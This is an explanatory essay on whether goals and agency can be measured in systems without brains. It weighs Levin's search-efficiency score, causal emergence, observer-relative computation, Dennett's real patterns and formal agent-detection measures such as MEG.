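A grain of sand is a closer comparison for the amoeba. A grain 10 micrometres across sinks 100 micrometres through water in about 1.1 seconds. Without gravity, the same L²/D formula gives about 230,000 seconds for jostling by water molecules to move it that far.

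| System | Blind search | Actual path | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoeba, 100 micrometres | 15,000–20,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.2–2.3 |
| Sinking sand grain, 100 micrometres | 230,000 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 5.3 |
| Flatworm in barium | 6 × 10²⁷ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds | 21 |
| Folding protein | 5 × 10³⁴ seconds | 1 second | 35 |
| Bubble sort, 100 numbers | about 10¹⁵⁸ swaps | 2,475 swaps | 155 |

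Bubble sort has the highest score because a list of 100 numbers has so many possible orders. With 10 numbers, the same rule scores 5.2, and with 1,000 it scores 2,562. Textbook selection sort needs only about 95 swaps for 100 numbers, 26 times fewer than bubble sort, yet its score is 156. K mainly reflects the size of the search space. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K automatically adjusts for the difficulty of the task, because a larger space means more work for both the system being measured and a blind search, but it usually adds far more work to the blind search.

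They do warn that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. Their example is a patch of brain with 10,000 neurons and a million connections. A random search could run over connection strengths, firing rates or sequences of spikes, and each choice would give a different K. They see this as an advantage because anyone who reports a K has to state these choices openly. That is better than calling a worm clever without saying what it is being compared with. They also anticipate the objection that every organism obviously beats chance, and reply that putting a number on it makes the claim testable, though sand also beats chance.

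K is most informative when two systems face the same problem. The blind-search term then cancels out, so if one amoeba reaches the food twice as fast as another, their scores differ by 0.3 whatever the size of the dish. But this is an ordinary comparison of speeds, which doesn't require a blind search. When the problems differ, the blind-search terms don't cancel, and the 19-point gap between the amoeba and the flatworm depends mostly on assumptions about dishes and genes.

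The formula leaves out some of what people mean by intelligence. Someone has to choose the goal first, and a protein that folds just as fast into a harmful shape would score the same as a healthy one. Neither estimate uses two of the five elements, evaluation and horizon. Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate a horizon of about 22,000 steps for the flatworm by dividing a six-hour phase of its stem cells' division into one-second steps, and they describe the result as predictive depth. But this calculation only measures how long the phase lasts, which doesn't show foresight. The same method would give a kettle that takes three minutes to boil a horizon of 180 steps.

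In *Evolution and Intelligence*, Levin ranks systems on an axis of persuadability, according to the kinds of interaction that work on them. K also fits poorly with this axis, because one can calculate K from a single run without interacting with the system.

Chis-Ciure and Levin ask what K measures if it doesn't measure cognition. For the protein and the sand, it measures how strongly physical forces favour one outcome over the alternatives. A better test of the amoeba would use a null model that follows the gradient but does nothing else. If real cells did better than this model, especially when something blocked the direct route, the difference would be worth explaining.

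### How much of the future is in the whole?

Causal emergence measures how much better we can predict a system's future from the state of the whole than from its parts one at a time. Researchers calculate it using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For example, learning how a fair coin landed reduces our uncertainty by one bit.

Suppose that at each step, two lights both come on if exactly one of them was on before, and otherwise both go off. If someone sets the lights at random, knowing both settings lets us predict the next step, which is one bit of information. Knowing only one setting gives us no information about the next step, because the result depends just as much on the other light.

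Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *Causal Architecture Dynamics Prior to Arrival of Self-replicators*, express the idea as

Φʳ = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(each part now; whole next)

where I is mutual information. For the two lights this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. But the subtraction goes wrong if the parts duplicate each other. Suppose that two lights always match and never change. Either one then predicts the next state completely, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A technique called integrated information decomposition avoids this double counting. The calculation has five steps:

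1. Record the level of every molecule over time.
2. Divide the molecules into two groups that share as little information as possible, because treating every molecule as a separate part would take too much computing.
3. Calculate how much the two groups together predict about the next moment.
4. Separate this into what one group predicts alone, what either group predicts, and what only the two together predict.
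5. Take the information that only the two together provide.

The score depends on what the system was doing during the recording. If nobody touches the first pair of lights, they go dark within two steps and stay dark, so the recording contains no information. A recording of a gene network that has settled into a steady state has none either. The network's score can therefore rise because its molecules have become more active, even though its equations are the same.

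### Hoel's version

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and colleagues introduced the term "causal emergence" in 2013 for a different measure, which compares a detailed description of a system with a coarser one. Suppose a device has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three, and it never leaves state 4. If we set the device to each state equally often, the current state gives us 0.81 bits of information about the next one. A coarser description calls the first three states "wandering" and the fourth "stuck". A wandering device stays wandering and a stuck one stays stuck, so if we set the device to each of these two states equally often, the current state gives us 1 bit. Hoel calls these quantities effective information, and the increase of 0.19 bits is the causal emergence.

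The coarse description does better because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) compares this to how error-correcting codes protect a message from noise. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the method from one comparison to all the scales of a system at once. A computer, for example, can be described at the scale of its circuits or of its software. Some systems are "top-heavy", with more of the causal contribution at the larger scales, and others are "bottom-heavy".

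The two measures can give different results. For the pair of lights that come on together, Φʳ is 1 bit, but Hoel's measure shows no causal emergence, because no grouping of the four states gives more than the one bit they already provide. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* lists a third approach, based on whether a large-scale process runs independently of its details. Evidence for causal emergence under one definition is therefore not evidence for it under the others.

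Each approach also has practical limits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Hoel's approach requires someone to choose how to group the states or to search for the best grouping, which is hard in a large system. Information decomposition avoids this choice in principle, but the method used in practice to find emergence in data is approximate and can miss cases.

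*Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025) summarises more basic objections that critics have raised to Hoel's measure. One is that effective information requires setting the system to every state equally often, though a real system may visit some states rarely or never. Another is that a coarse description may only give a better explanation, while all the real causes are at the detailed level.

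Comolatti and Hoel reply by testing a dozen other measures of causation from philosophy, statistics and psychology. They found causal emergence with every measure, under various assumptions about how often each state occurs. Effective information was the most conservative. They explain the consistent emergence by showing that all the measures combine how reliably a cause produces its effect with how far the effect depends on that cause and not on others.

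The agreement among measures is a good answer to the charge that causal emergence is a quirk of one formula. It is weaker as independent confirmation, since the measures share the same ingredients and some are mathematically identical. It also doesn't settle whether the larger scale has any causal effect of its own. Comolatti and Hoel say that whether causal emergence is interpreted as causal work, information or explanation depends on which measure one uses.

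They add that in many systems without randomness, the detailed description scores higher than the coarser one, so causal emergence is negative. This matters for gene networks because the usual differential-equation models have no randomness. Real cells are noisy, so Hoel's measure is more likely to find causal emergence in them. Klein, Hoel and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution and emergence*, studied networks of interacting proteins from over 1,800 species because noise makes it unclear at which scale to analyse a cell.

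### What happens when a network learns

In *Associative conditioning in gene regulatory network models increases integrative causal emergence*, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) used the information-decomposition approach to measure how conditioning raised causal emergence in models of gene networks. A clustering program sorted the responses of their 29 networks into five types, which correlated with biological categories but did not match the usual ways of classifying networks by structure or function. The journal published a correction in February 2026, so the corrected figures are the ones to use.

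Pigozzi and colleagues conclude that learning can "reify" an agent, that is, make it more real as something over and above its parts. That would be important, because claims about agency need some way to identify the agent. But crediting the rise to learning would require showing that it is larger than the rise in networks that got the same stimuli at unrelated times. Otherwise, stimulation in general could have caused it.

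This worry is more than theoretical, because the gain persists after the memory is erased. *AI-Guided Resetting of Memories in Gene Regulatory Network Models* calls this effect a ratchet, because a network that learns and then forgets ends up more integrated than it began, and suggests that the effect may have mattered in evolution. It also reports that networks with higher causal emergence tend to learn better.

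If the score stays high after the network has forgotten, it can't be measuring the association. It might measure some lasting change that makes the network easier to train. Or the erasing stimulus might have reversed only the response the researchers tested and left other changes in place, such as leftover protein in models that never break it down. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by retraining the networks. If the first is right, a network that has learned and forgotten should pick up a new association more easily than one that received the same stimuli unpaired. The score should also rise in models that make and destroy all their molecules, where nothing can be left over.

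Levin has a financial interest in the answer. He co-founded Astonishing Labs, a company that funds some of this research at Tufts and hopes to use the learning abilities of molecular networks in medicine.

### Unity before life

Pigozzi and Levin applied the measure to GARD, a model of chemistry before life. In GARD, a cluster of molecules grows by picking up more from its surroundings, and some of the 100 types of molecule speed up the arrival of others. A cluster starts with 40 molecules and splits at random into two when it reaches 80. The program follows one of the halves for 100 generations. Some clusters settle into a mix of molecules that recurs after each split. These clusters count as self-replicators in the model, although they have no genes.

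In 100 runs, causal emergence showed no overall trend, but most runs had sudden spikes. It was positively correlated with self-replication in 73 runs, and the correlation was statistically significant in 54 of those. The significance results are less reliable than they look, because the test assumes that successive moments are independent, and the researchers found that they were strongly related. This problem doesn't affect the count of 73, because the runs were independent of one another. That many positive correlations would be very unlikely if causal emergence and self-replication were unrelated.

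The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict replication in the last three quarters of a run from causal emergence in the first quarter. It did better than neural networks given the molecule counts or the flows between types. The clusters spent 88% of their time replicating, so on average the first replicator must have appeared within the first 12% of the run. The network therefore mostly predicted when clusters would continue or resume replicating, although the researchers interpret the result as predicting the arrival of replicators.

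To test whether causal emergence helps cause replication, Pigozzi and Levin intervened after each split. They tried adding or removing a molecule of each type, then kept the change that raised causal emergence most in one set of runs and the change that lowered it most in another.

| | Causal emergence raised | No intervention | Causal emergence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of replicators (steps) | 874 | 716 | 559 |
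| Share of time spent replicating | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Consistency from step to step | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Raising causal emergence made replicators last longer, and lowering it did the opposite. However, replicators appeared hardly any sooner, and consistency improved in both sets of runs, though according to the text, lowering causal emergence made it worse. Perhaps any change of one molecule per generation improves consistency. Runs with a random change each generation would test this, but the only comparison was with runs that had no changes.

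Even with that control, it would be hard to show that causal emergence itself helps replicators survive. A molecule that raises it may also be a good catalyst, which helps replicators survive too. One could check by choosing changes that raise causal emergence while keeping total catalysis the same. The height of a spike had no significant relation to replication, which is surprising if causal emergence is the "control knob" that Pigozzi and Levin describe.

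### Does a high score mean that something is conscious?

The symbol Φ comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information as a whole. Despite this link to a theory of consciousness, there are several gaps between a rise in causal emergence and the presence of conscious experience.

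Φʳ differs from the quantity that Tononi's theory equates with consciousness. That quantity, in the current theory, depends on what a physical system's parts would do if someone put them into every possible state, whereas Levin's group calculates Φʳ from a record of what a model did. The theory's supporters also deny that simulating a conscious system on an ordinary computer makes the computer conscious, because they think consciousness depends on how the chips are connected. So even if the theory is right, a high Φʳ in a simulated gene network doesn't imply that the simulation has experiences. The theory might give a different answer for a real cell, but someone would have to measure the cell itself to find out.

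Many researchers also doubt the theory. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, and Aaronson took this as a reason to reject the theory. In 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, a label that others in the field thought unfair.

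Chis-Ciure and Levin argue that the molecules, behaviours and information measures that people cite as signs of consciousness in brains also occur elsewhere in the body. They do not claim that cells or tissues are conscious. They say that, to whatever extent consciousness accompanies these features, we should take seriously the possibility that it exists outside brains.

Some evidence links emergence to consciousness within brains. In 2023, for example, Andrea Luppi and colleagues reported that brain activity was less emergent in patients with disorders of consciousness. But a measure can track consciousness in a brain without being a sign of it elsewhere. For example, a brain uses less glucose under general anaesthesia, but yeast's use of glucose isn't evidence that yeast is conscious.

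Researchers can check a measure in humans against what people report when they wake up. A gene network can't report anything, so we can't tell from a change in its score whether the measure still relates to experience.

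## Is the goal in the system or in the observer's description?

The amoeba's search efficiency rose from about 2 to 5.7 when we compared it with a different kind of blind search, although the amoeba's behaviour had not changed. Other results also depend on the observer. In the study that put walls in the path of gene networks, the researchers chose which molecules to include, which two to plot, which end points to call goals and how to score a deviation. The choice between counting neighbouring pairs and counting all pairs determines whether a sorting list ever moves backwards.

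The objection is that an observer who can choose the boundary, the states, the target and the score will find a problem and a solution almost anywhere. For example, an observer could say that a puddle on a path has the goal of drying up. The puddle still dries up if someone adds water, and if a plastic sheet stops it from evaporating, it soaks into the ground instead. It even seems to pass William James's test of reaching the same end by other means. But drying up counts as success only because the observer chose it as the target.

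An observer can also turn a failure into a success by describing the goal differently. When an immovable number keeps cell-view bubble sort from fully sorting a list, the program has failed if the goal is a sorted list. But if the goal is a state in which no number has a move left, the program always succeeds, because that is where it stops.

### A rock that sorts numbers

The best-known version of this objection is about computers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that the wall behind his back was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. The voltages in a computer chip are 0s and 1s only because someone treats them that way. Searle concluded that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a system computes only under a description some observer has chosen.

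Searle's view of functions can be used to challenge the cybernetic idea of a goal. He contrasted computers with thermostats and carburettors, which engineers define by their physical effects. This contrast seems to protect the cybernetic idea, since returning a room to 20 degrees is a physical effect. But in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that functions are observer-relative too. The heart pumps blood whether or not anyone cares, but calling this its function adds that we value survival. A critic can likewise argue that biologists discover which attractor a network settles into, but add the idea that the network was trying to reach it.

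In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam tried to prove that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited set of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996) sets out and answers the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam's argument also applies to sorting. Suppose a rock lies on the ground for three minutes. It never returns to exactly the same physical state, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. We can label its states in the first minute "3, 1, 2", in the second "1, 3, 2" and in the third "1, 2, 3". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the steps of bubble sort in the right order.

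Chalmers replies that these labels cover only what actually happened, while a real implementation must also match the algorithm in cases that didn't occur. If the list had been 2, 3, 1, bubble sort would have produced 2, 1, 3 and then 1, 2, 3, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those steps. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock might not even have gone through the same states.

Chalmers then points out that a slightly better fake gets around this reply. It uses a reliable timer and a knob with six settings, one for each order of three numbers. We label every combination of time and setting with the order that bubble sort would have reached by then. If the knob had pointed to "2, 3, 1", the labels would have gone through 2, 1, 3 to 1, 2, 3, just as bubble sort does.

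To exclude this fake, Chalmers requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. If someone changes just the second number in a real list halfway through the sort, the remaining swaps will change to match. The timer and knob have no part that holds the second number. A fake could pass this test in principle, but one with three parts would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

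This still leaves the observer some choice, because most systems implement several computations at once. Shagrir regards that as a remaining problem for anyone who thinks implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. Chalmers thinks it is harmless, because we choose which computation to talk about, but whether the system performs it is a matter of fact.

### Real tendencies and goals

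Chalmers's reply applies well to goals, because saying that a system has a goal already means saying that it would return to its course if someone pushed it off. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open system matches the states a program passes through in one run. But matching a single run is never enough to show that a system has a goal.

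This part of the objection doesn't undermine the conditioning experiments either. Biswas and colleagues' program assigned molecules to the roles of the food and the bell, but the network's equations determined how the target responded.

The reply is incomplete, because the puddle would also dry out by another route if someone covered it. Disturbing a system can therefore show whether a tendency is real or invented, but not whether it deserves to be called a goal.

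The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes another reply to Putnam, from the philosopher Jack Copeland. Putnam picked a computation first and then divided up the rock's history to fit it. Copeland argues that an observer must fix the labels beforehand and then see whether the system follows them. Naming the target and the score before a run would be a good rule for experiments on goals too, because an observer who waits to see where the system stops and calls that its goal can't turn out to be wrong.

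### How much the programme concedes

Levin's group accepts much of the objection. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard cognitive claims as relative to an observer, and cite Dennett's intentional stance and "polycomputing" in support. Bongard and Levin (2022) explain polycomputing in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*. A material polycomputes if one part of it does two or more computations at the same time. Bongard, a roboticist, has demonstrated this by using sound waves to perform several logical operations at once in a material made of grains.

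They hold that something is a computer to the extent that treating it as one helps an observer predict and control it better than rival descriptions do. Putnam's rock doesn't count as a computer on this view, because they also require that evolution or a designer could have produced the material to give particular results, and that other parts of the material, or other devices, can read those results.

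They also count parts of the body as observers. Each part of an organism responds to its neighbours in its own way, so a cell can polycompute without a scientist watching. This is a good answer to the worry that a gene network needs a biologist in order to compute. But the motor of *E. coli* "observes" the protein CheY only in the sense that CheY changes which way the motor turns. If that counts as observing, computation depends on ordinary causes and effects, which don't depend on anyone's point of view.

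Bongard and Levin exclude combustion engines from the machines that compute because nobody has found a way to make one compute, though they add that a discovery could change this. The discovery would change only our knowledge, since the engine would have had the capacity all along. Similarly, whether training with a series of stimuli would change a gene network's response is a fact about the network, even if nobody can find the series.

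### When is a pattern real?

Dennett's own position depends less on observers than one might expect from these citations. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) starts with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule for the bars takes far fewer. If nine dots are the wrong colour, adding a list of exceptions at about ten bits each still keeps the message much shorter than 900 bits. As the errors increase, the saving shrinks, and eventually the rule is no help.

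Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing all of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Observers differ in which patterns they can see and which they care about, but they don't create the patterns.

Conway's Game of Life shows how much work the intentional stance can save. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of around ten trillion of its squares. An observer taking what Dennett calls the physical stance could predict the computer's next move by applying the game's rule to trillions of squares for hundreds of thousands of steps. The design stance treats the pattern as a computer that works as intended. The intentional stance treats it as a player who wants to win, so predicting the next move only requires finding a good one, though the prediction will sometimes be wrong.

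Two different patterns can both be real. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. They sometimes disagree, and each wins some of those bets. Both may do well over the long run, and there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct. Dennett therefore allows that the choice between them is up to the observer. But an account is still wrong if people who bet on it consistently lose. Dennett gives the example of astrology, since nobody has got rich by betting on the patterns its followers see.

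This standard is easy to meet. "It dries out" is much shorter than a list of the puddle's depth every minute, so the puddle has a real pattern. The clustering of numbers by algotype is also a real pattern, to the extent that it exceeds the clustering in the control. Neither pattern shows that there is a goal. To show that, a description in terms of goals would have to compress the data better than a short description that leaves goals out.

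### Do goals beat mechanisms?

A thermostat, a small gene network and a sorting list are good cases for this comparison because we know how each one works.

In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch at 20 degrees, which turns on the heater. The goal description, "it keeps the room at 20 degrees", is slightly shorter but less informative. If a nearby lamp heats the thermostat, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. Anyone who knows about the strip can predict this. Someone taking the intentional stance can also predict it by adding that the thermostat "believes" the room is warm, but only after working out what the lamp does to the strip. The goal description is more useful to people who don't know what kind of thermostat they have, because it also works for one with a chip inside. Dennett calls this advantage portability.

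In the circuit where genes A and B shut each other off, whichever is higher when we leave the circuit alone will stay higher. This rule covers nearly everything the circuit does. Someone who thinks the circuit is trying to keep A high can also predict that it will recover from a small disturbance, but not how large a disturbance it can recover from. If we add enough B to flip the circuit, it will then return to the high-B state after small disturbances just as reliably. We would have to say that its goal had changed, but the rule would still hold.

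Larger networks are harder to summarise. A Boolean model with 25 genes has about 34 million possible states, so a short description would be valuable. "It has learned to associate TPX2 with WEE1" is short and correctly implies that TPX2 alone now has an effect. But a reader who knows about conditioning in dogs will also expect other things, such as the network keeping the first association while it learns a second. Every one of the differential-equation models lost both associations. A map of which inputs lead to which end states, like the ones Pietak and Levin make, does not create such false expectations.

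The sorting list seems to be the strongest case for describing a system by its goal. Specifying one order of 100 different numbers takes about 525 bits, and "it tries to get into order" gives the final order from any start, but so does "it is a sorting program". A third description, for bubble sort, is that each swap corrects one wrongly ordered pair and the swaps continue until no more are possible. This also predicts how many swaps an undamaged list will need, and that the numbers on each side of an immovable frozen cell will be sorted separately. Someone relying on the goal would expect the numbers to get past the frozen cell, which happens in selection sort but not in bubble sort, even though both have the same goal.

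So in these three cases, describing the system in terms of goals is often convenient, but no better than the best short alternative. A goal description would be more useful for a system that reached its target in so many different ways that no short account of the mechanism covered them all. A chess player is like this, and an animal regrowing a limb might be. But nobody knows the full mechanism of limb regrowth, so we can only compare the goal description with incomplete accounts, and we can't yet tell whether it would still be better if we knew more.

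Researchers could run the comparison as a betting game. One group would get a description of a system in terms of its goals, and another would get the best short description that doesn't mention goals. Both groups would have the same amount of time to bet on how the system responds to disturbances that neither has seen.

### Useful or true?

Unlike Dennett, Chis-Ciure and Levin judge a cognitive description by the discoveries and capabilities it leads to. A false idea can pass this test. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines while wrongly thinking of heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. Similarly, comparing a gene network to Pavlov's dog was a good reason to stimulate two molecules together, and would have been even if every experiment had failed.

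Several critics object to inferring that a description is true because it is useful. Searle observes that we could describe a nail as calculating how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood. Such descriptions can be useful, but nobody would understand hammering better by supposing that nails follow an algorithm. Adams's charge of equivocation over words like "learn" is a version of the same objection.

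*The beginnings of purpose*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, discusses the same problem in Levin and Dennett's 2020 essay. Most biologists who say that a plant "wants" animals to eat its seeds will admit, if pressed, that they mean it metaphorically. Levin and Dennett think this caution holds biology back. The blogger is open to talk of purpose but asks what harm an occasional disclaimer would do. A commenter also raises the problem of whose goal it is. Making toast seems to be the goal of the people who build and use toasters, and the toaster only carries it out. The blogger finds it more natural to credit a robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of returning to its charger, since it starts the trip itself.

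The critics have a point, because the programme's own publications contain both kinds of claim. Bongard and Levin call all scientific concepts metaphors that differ in how useful they are, and Chis-Ciure and Levin say that cognitive claims aren't a "unique ground truth". But Chis-Ciure and Levin also write that experiments have shown learning and decision-making in many systems without brains, and Pigozzi and colleagues conclude that learning can make an agent more real. A student thesis, *Exploring the TAME Framework* by de Vries, quotes Levin as saying that the engineering approach is about truth and about "ethically relating to beings around us". Knowing which tools control a system isn't enough to relate to it ethically, because anything we owe it must depend on what the system is like.

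A pragmatist could answer that "true" only means "works better than the alternatives", whether the claim is about electrons or goals. This position is consistent, and Bongard and Levin come close to it. But it makes the comparison with alternatives more important. If a description in terms of attractors works as well as one in terms of goals, a pragmatist has no reason to say that the system really has a goal.

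### Seeing too much and seeing too little

People easily see purpose in what they watch. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens. They asked 34 of them to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the shapes as people chasing, fighting and hiding.

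The students saw a real pattern. Heider and Simmel had animated the cardboard shapes themselves, and "the big triangle chases the small one" is a good summary of part of the film, even though the triangles didn't want anything.

A plot of a gene network's path can have a similar effect. A point that meets a wall, slides along it and then heads for its old destination looks determined to get there, even when nothing in the equations responds to the wall. This impression may be a reason to investigate whether the network pursues a goal, but it is not evidence that it does.

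Chis-Ciure and Levin worry more about the opposite error. They argue that people notice intelligence mainly in medium-sized objects moving through ordinary space at medium speeds, so we are likely to miss it in a tissue that changes its chemistry over days. They describe the search for unfamiliar intelligence as "an IQ test for the observer". The reception of Beatrice Gelber's work on *Paramecium* gives them some support, if Gershman and colleagues are right that critics dismissed the work partly because they assumed a single cell couldn't learn.

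Unlike an IQ test, though, these tests have no answer key. De Vries points out that a system's place on Levin's scale of persuadability depends partly on the skill of the people who test it. Researchers can therefore always blame the experimenter when training fails and credit the system when it succeeds. If they do, a system can move up the scale but never down.

Controls would make negative results informative. A method for training cells should detect an association in *E. coli* engineered to store one, and none in the same bacteria without the circuit. If a method passes both tests but detects no association in a natural network after a thorough search, that is some evidence that the network cannot store one.

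People probably see too much purpose in things that move like animals and too little in things that don't. Researchers could measure both errors by showing observers unlabelled recordings of simulated networks, some with a component that responds to being stuck and some that only slide past obstacles. They could then count how often observers credit the second kind with finding a way around, and how often they fail to credit the first.

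## Can mathematics decide when a system should be described as an agent?

Several researchers have tried to calculate whether a system is better described in terms of goals or mechanisms. Many of them work on artificial intelligence, and their tests assume that someone can record every input and output or rerun the system at will. This is easy with a sorting program or a simulated gene network but hard with a living cell.

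### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system will do. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal, and we predict its outputs by working out what would best achieve that goal. Let D be the probability that the mechanical descriptions, averaged together, give to the system's actual behaviour, and let G be the same for the goal-based descriptions. If we start out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

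P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The mechanical rules could use only the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was nearly 300 million times as probable under the mechanical rules as under the goals. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the ratio was about 940 to 1 in favour of the goals. A clumsy route to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, still counted as agent behaviour because that balloon was hard to reach.

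The formula compares only the descriptions on its lists. It rated random movement as 92% likely to come from a device, although neither list predicted that movement well. Another path turned at every wall. An observer might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but the formula couldn't consider that goal because it wasn't among the four listed.

The descriptions also need starting weights. One option is to favour short descriptions by giving one of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If computing time is ignored, a mechanical description can include a general method for working out what any agent would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most roughly the length of that method. If computing time does count, Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent, because the time spent planning isn't counted against goal-based descriptions. They suggest compensating with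 a larger penalty on goals, for example by counting each bit twice. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine how large this penalty should be, and its size decides the result in close cases.

### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as something that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if those actions had different effects. The paper criticises methods that look only at what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks it perfectly without trying to. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

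A system follows policy π(e) when its actions have effects e. It is an agent if π(e) differs from π(e′) for some change in effects, from e to e′, that it has a chance to learn about. The difference must also disappear if its actions no longer affect anything, which rules out systems that the change alters in some way other than through the effects of their actions.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way the other 25%. Trying to go right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and trying to go left 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, trying to go left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has time to learn this will switch.

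We can also use the test to identify the mouse's goal. If we arrange things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that it cares about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### How goal-directed is the mouse?

MacDermott, who worked on the causal test, later pointed out a weakness in it. The test requires someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" that govern the others. The same mouse can be described with or without these labels, and the test finds an agent only when the description includes them.

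MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without the labels and replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They ask how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal with some level of skill. For a single choice among n actions, the score is

MEG = the maximum over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". E is the average over what the system actually does, and π_β(action) is the model's probability for that action. This probability is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where utility measures how well the goal is met. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes more likely.

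In their version of the example, the mouse can see where the cheese is and there is no ice. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score measures how unlikely it is that the system's success or failure is an accident. It is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect.

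The score also depends on which goals the analyst considers. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal area on a grid. When they enlarged the area from one square to four, the best policy's score for that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But when a program searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed at around 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the area, as if only those were its goal.

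If we allow goals about the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because some goal rewards exactly what it does. If we leave out the variable that a system's goal is about, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of the evidence for goals that a given set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

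### When does a state count as a belief?

A different approach starts from what is inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently interpret a physical state as a belief. An "interpretation map", ψ, assigns probabilities about the outside world to each internal state m. The map is consistent if, whenever an input s moves the system from state m to state m′,

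ψ(m′) = ψ(m), updated on s by Bayes' rule

One example is a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. We can interpret it as working out whether a coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. If both were equally likely at the start, a count of 3 means odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, in favour of two thirds. Another head should double the odds, and it does raise the count to 4, which means 16 to 1.

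But we can just as consistently interpret the counter as choosing between a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time and one that lands heads a quarter of the time. A count of 3 then means odds of 27 to 1. The way the counter works determines which interpretations are consistent, but the observer chooses among them because nothing in the counter determines which one it "believes".

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to act for a reward without seeing the whole situation. A system counts as solving one if its beliefs are consistent and its action in every state is the best one given those beliefs:

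action(m) = π*(ψ(m))

where π* is the best possible policy. The reward need not exist physically, since it is part of the interpretation. This is a strict standard, because it requires perfect reasoning and perfect choices, and Biehl and Virgo don't claim that all agents meet it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, part of the same research programme (2025), looks only at a system's outward behaviour and leaves its internal states out.

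It is easy to interpret a system as having beliefs if we don't require its choices to be perfect. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a system can keep things within a desired range, an observer can interpret it as having a model of its environment. Suppose we want a room to stay between 19 and 25 degrees. A thermostat's switch closes below 20, which turns on the heater. If the room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one with it off, it can alternate between 19 degrees with the switch closed and 20 degrees with the switch open. We can read the closed switch as the belief that the room is at 19 and the open switch as the belief that it is at 20. These beliefs are always correct and update as they should.

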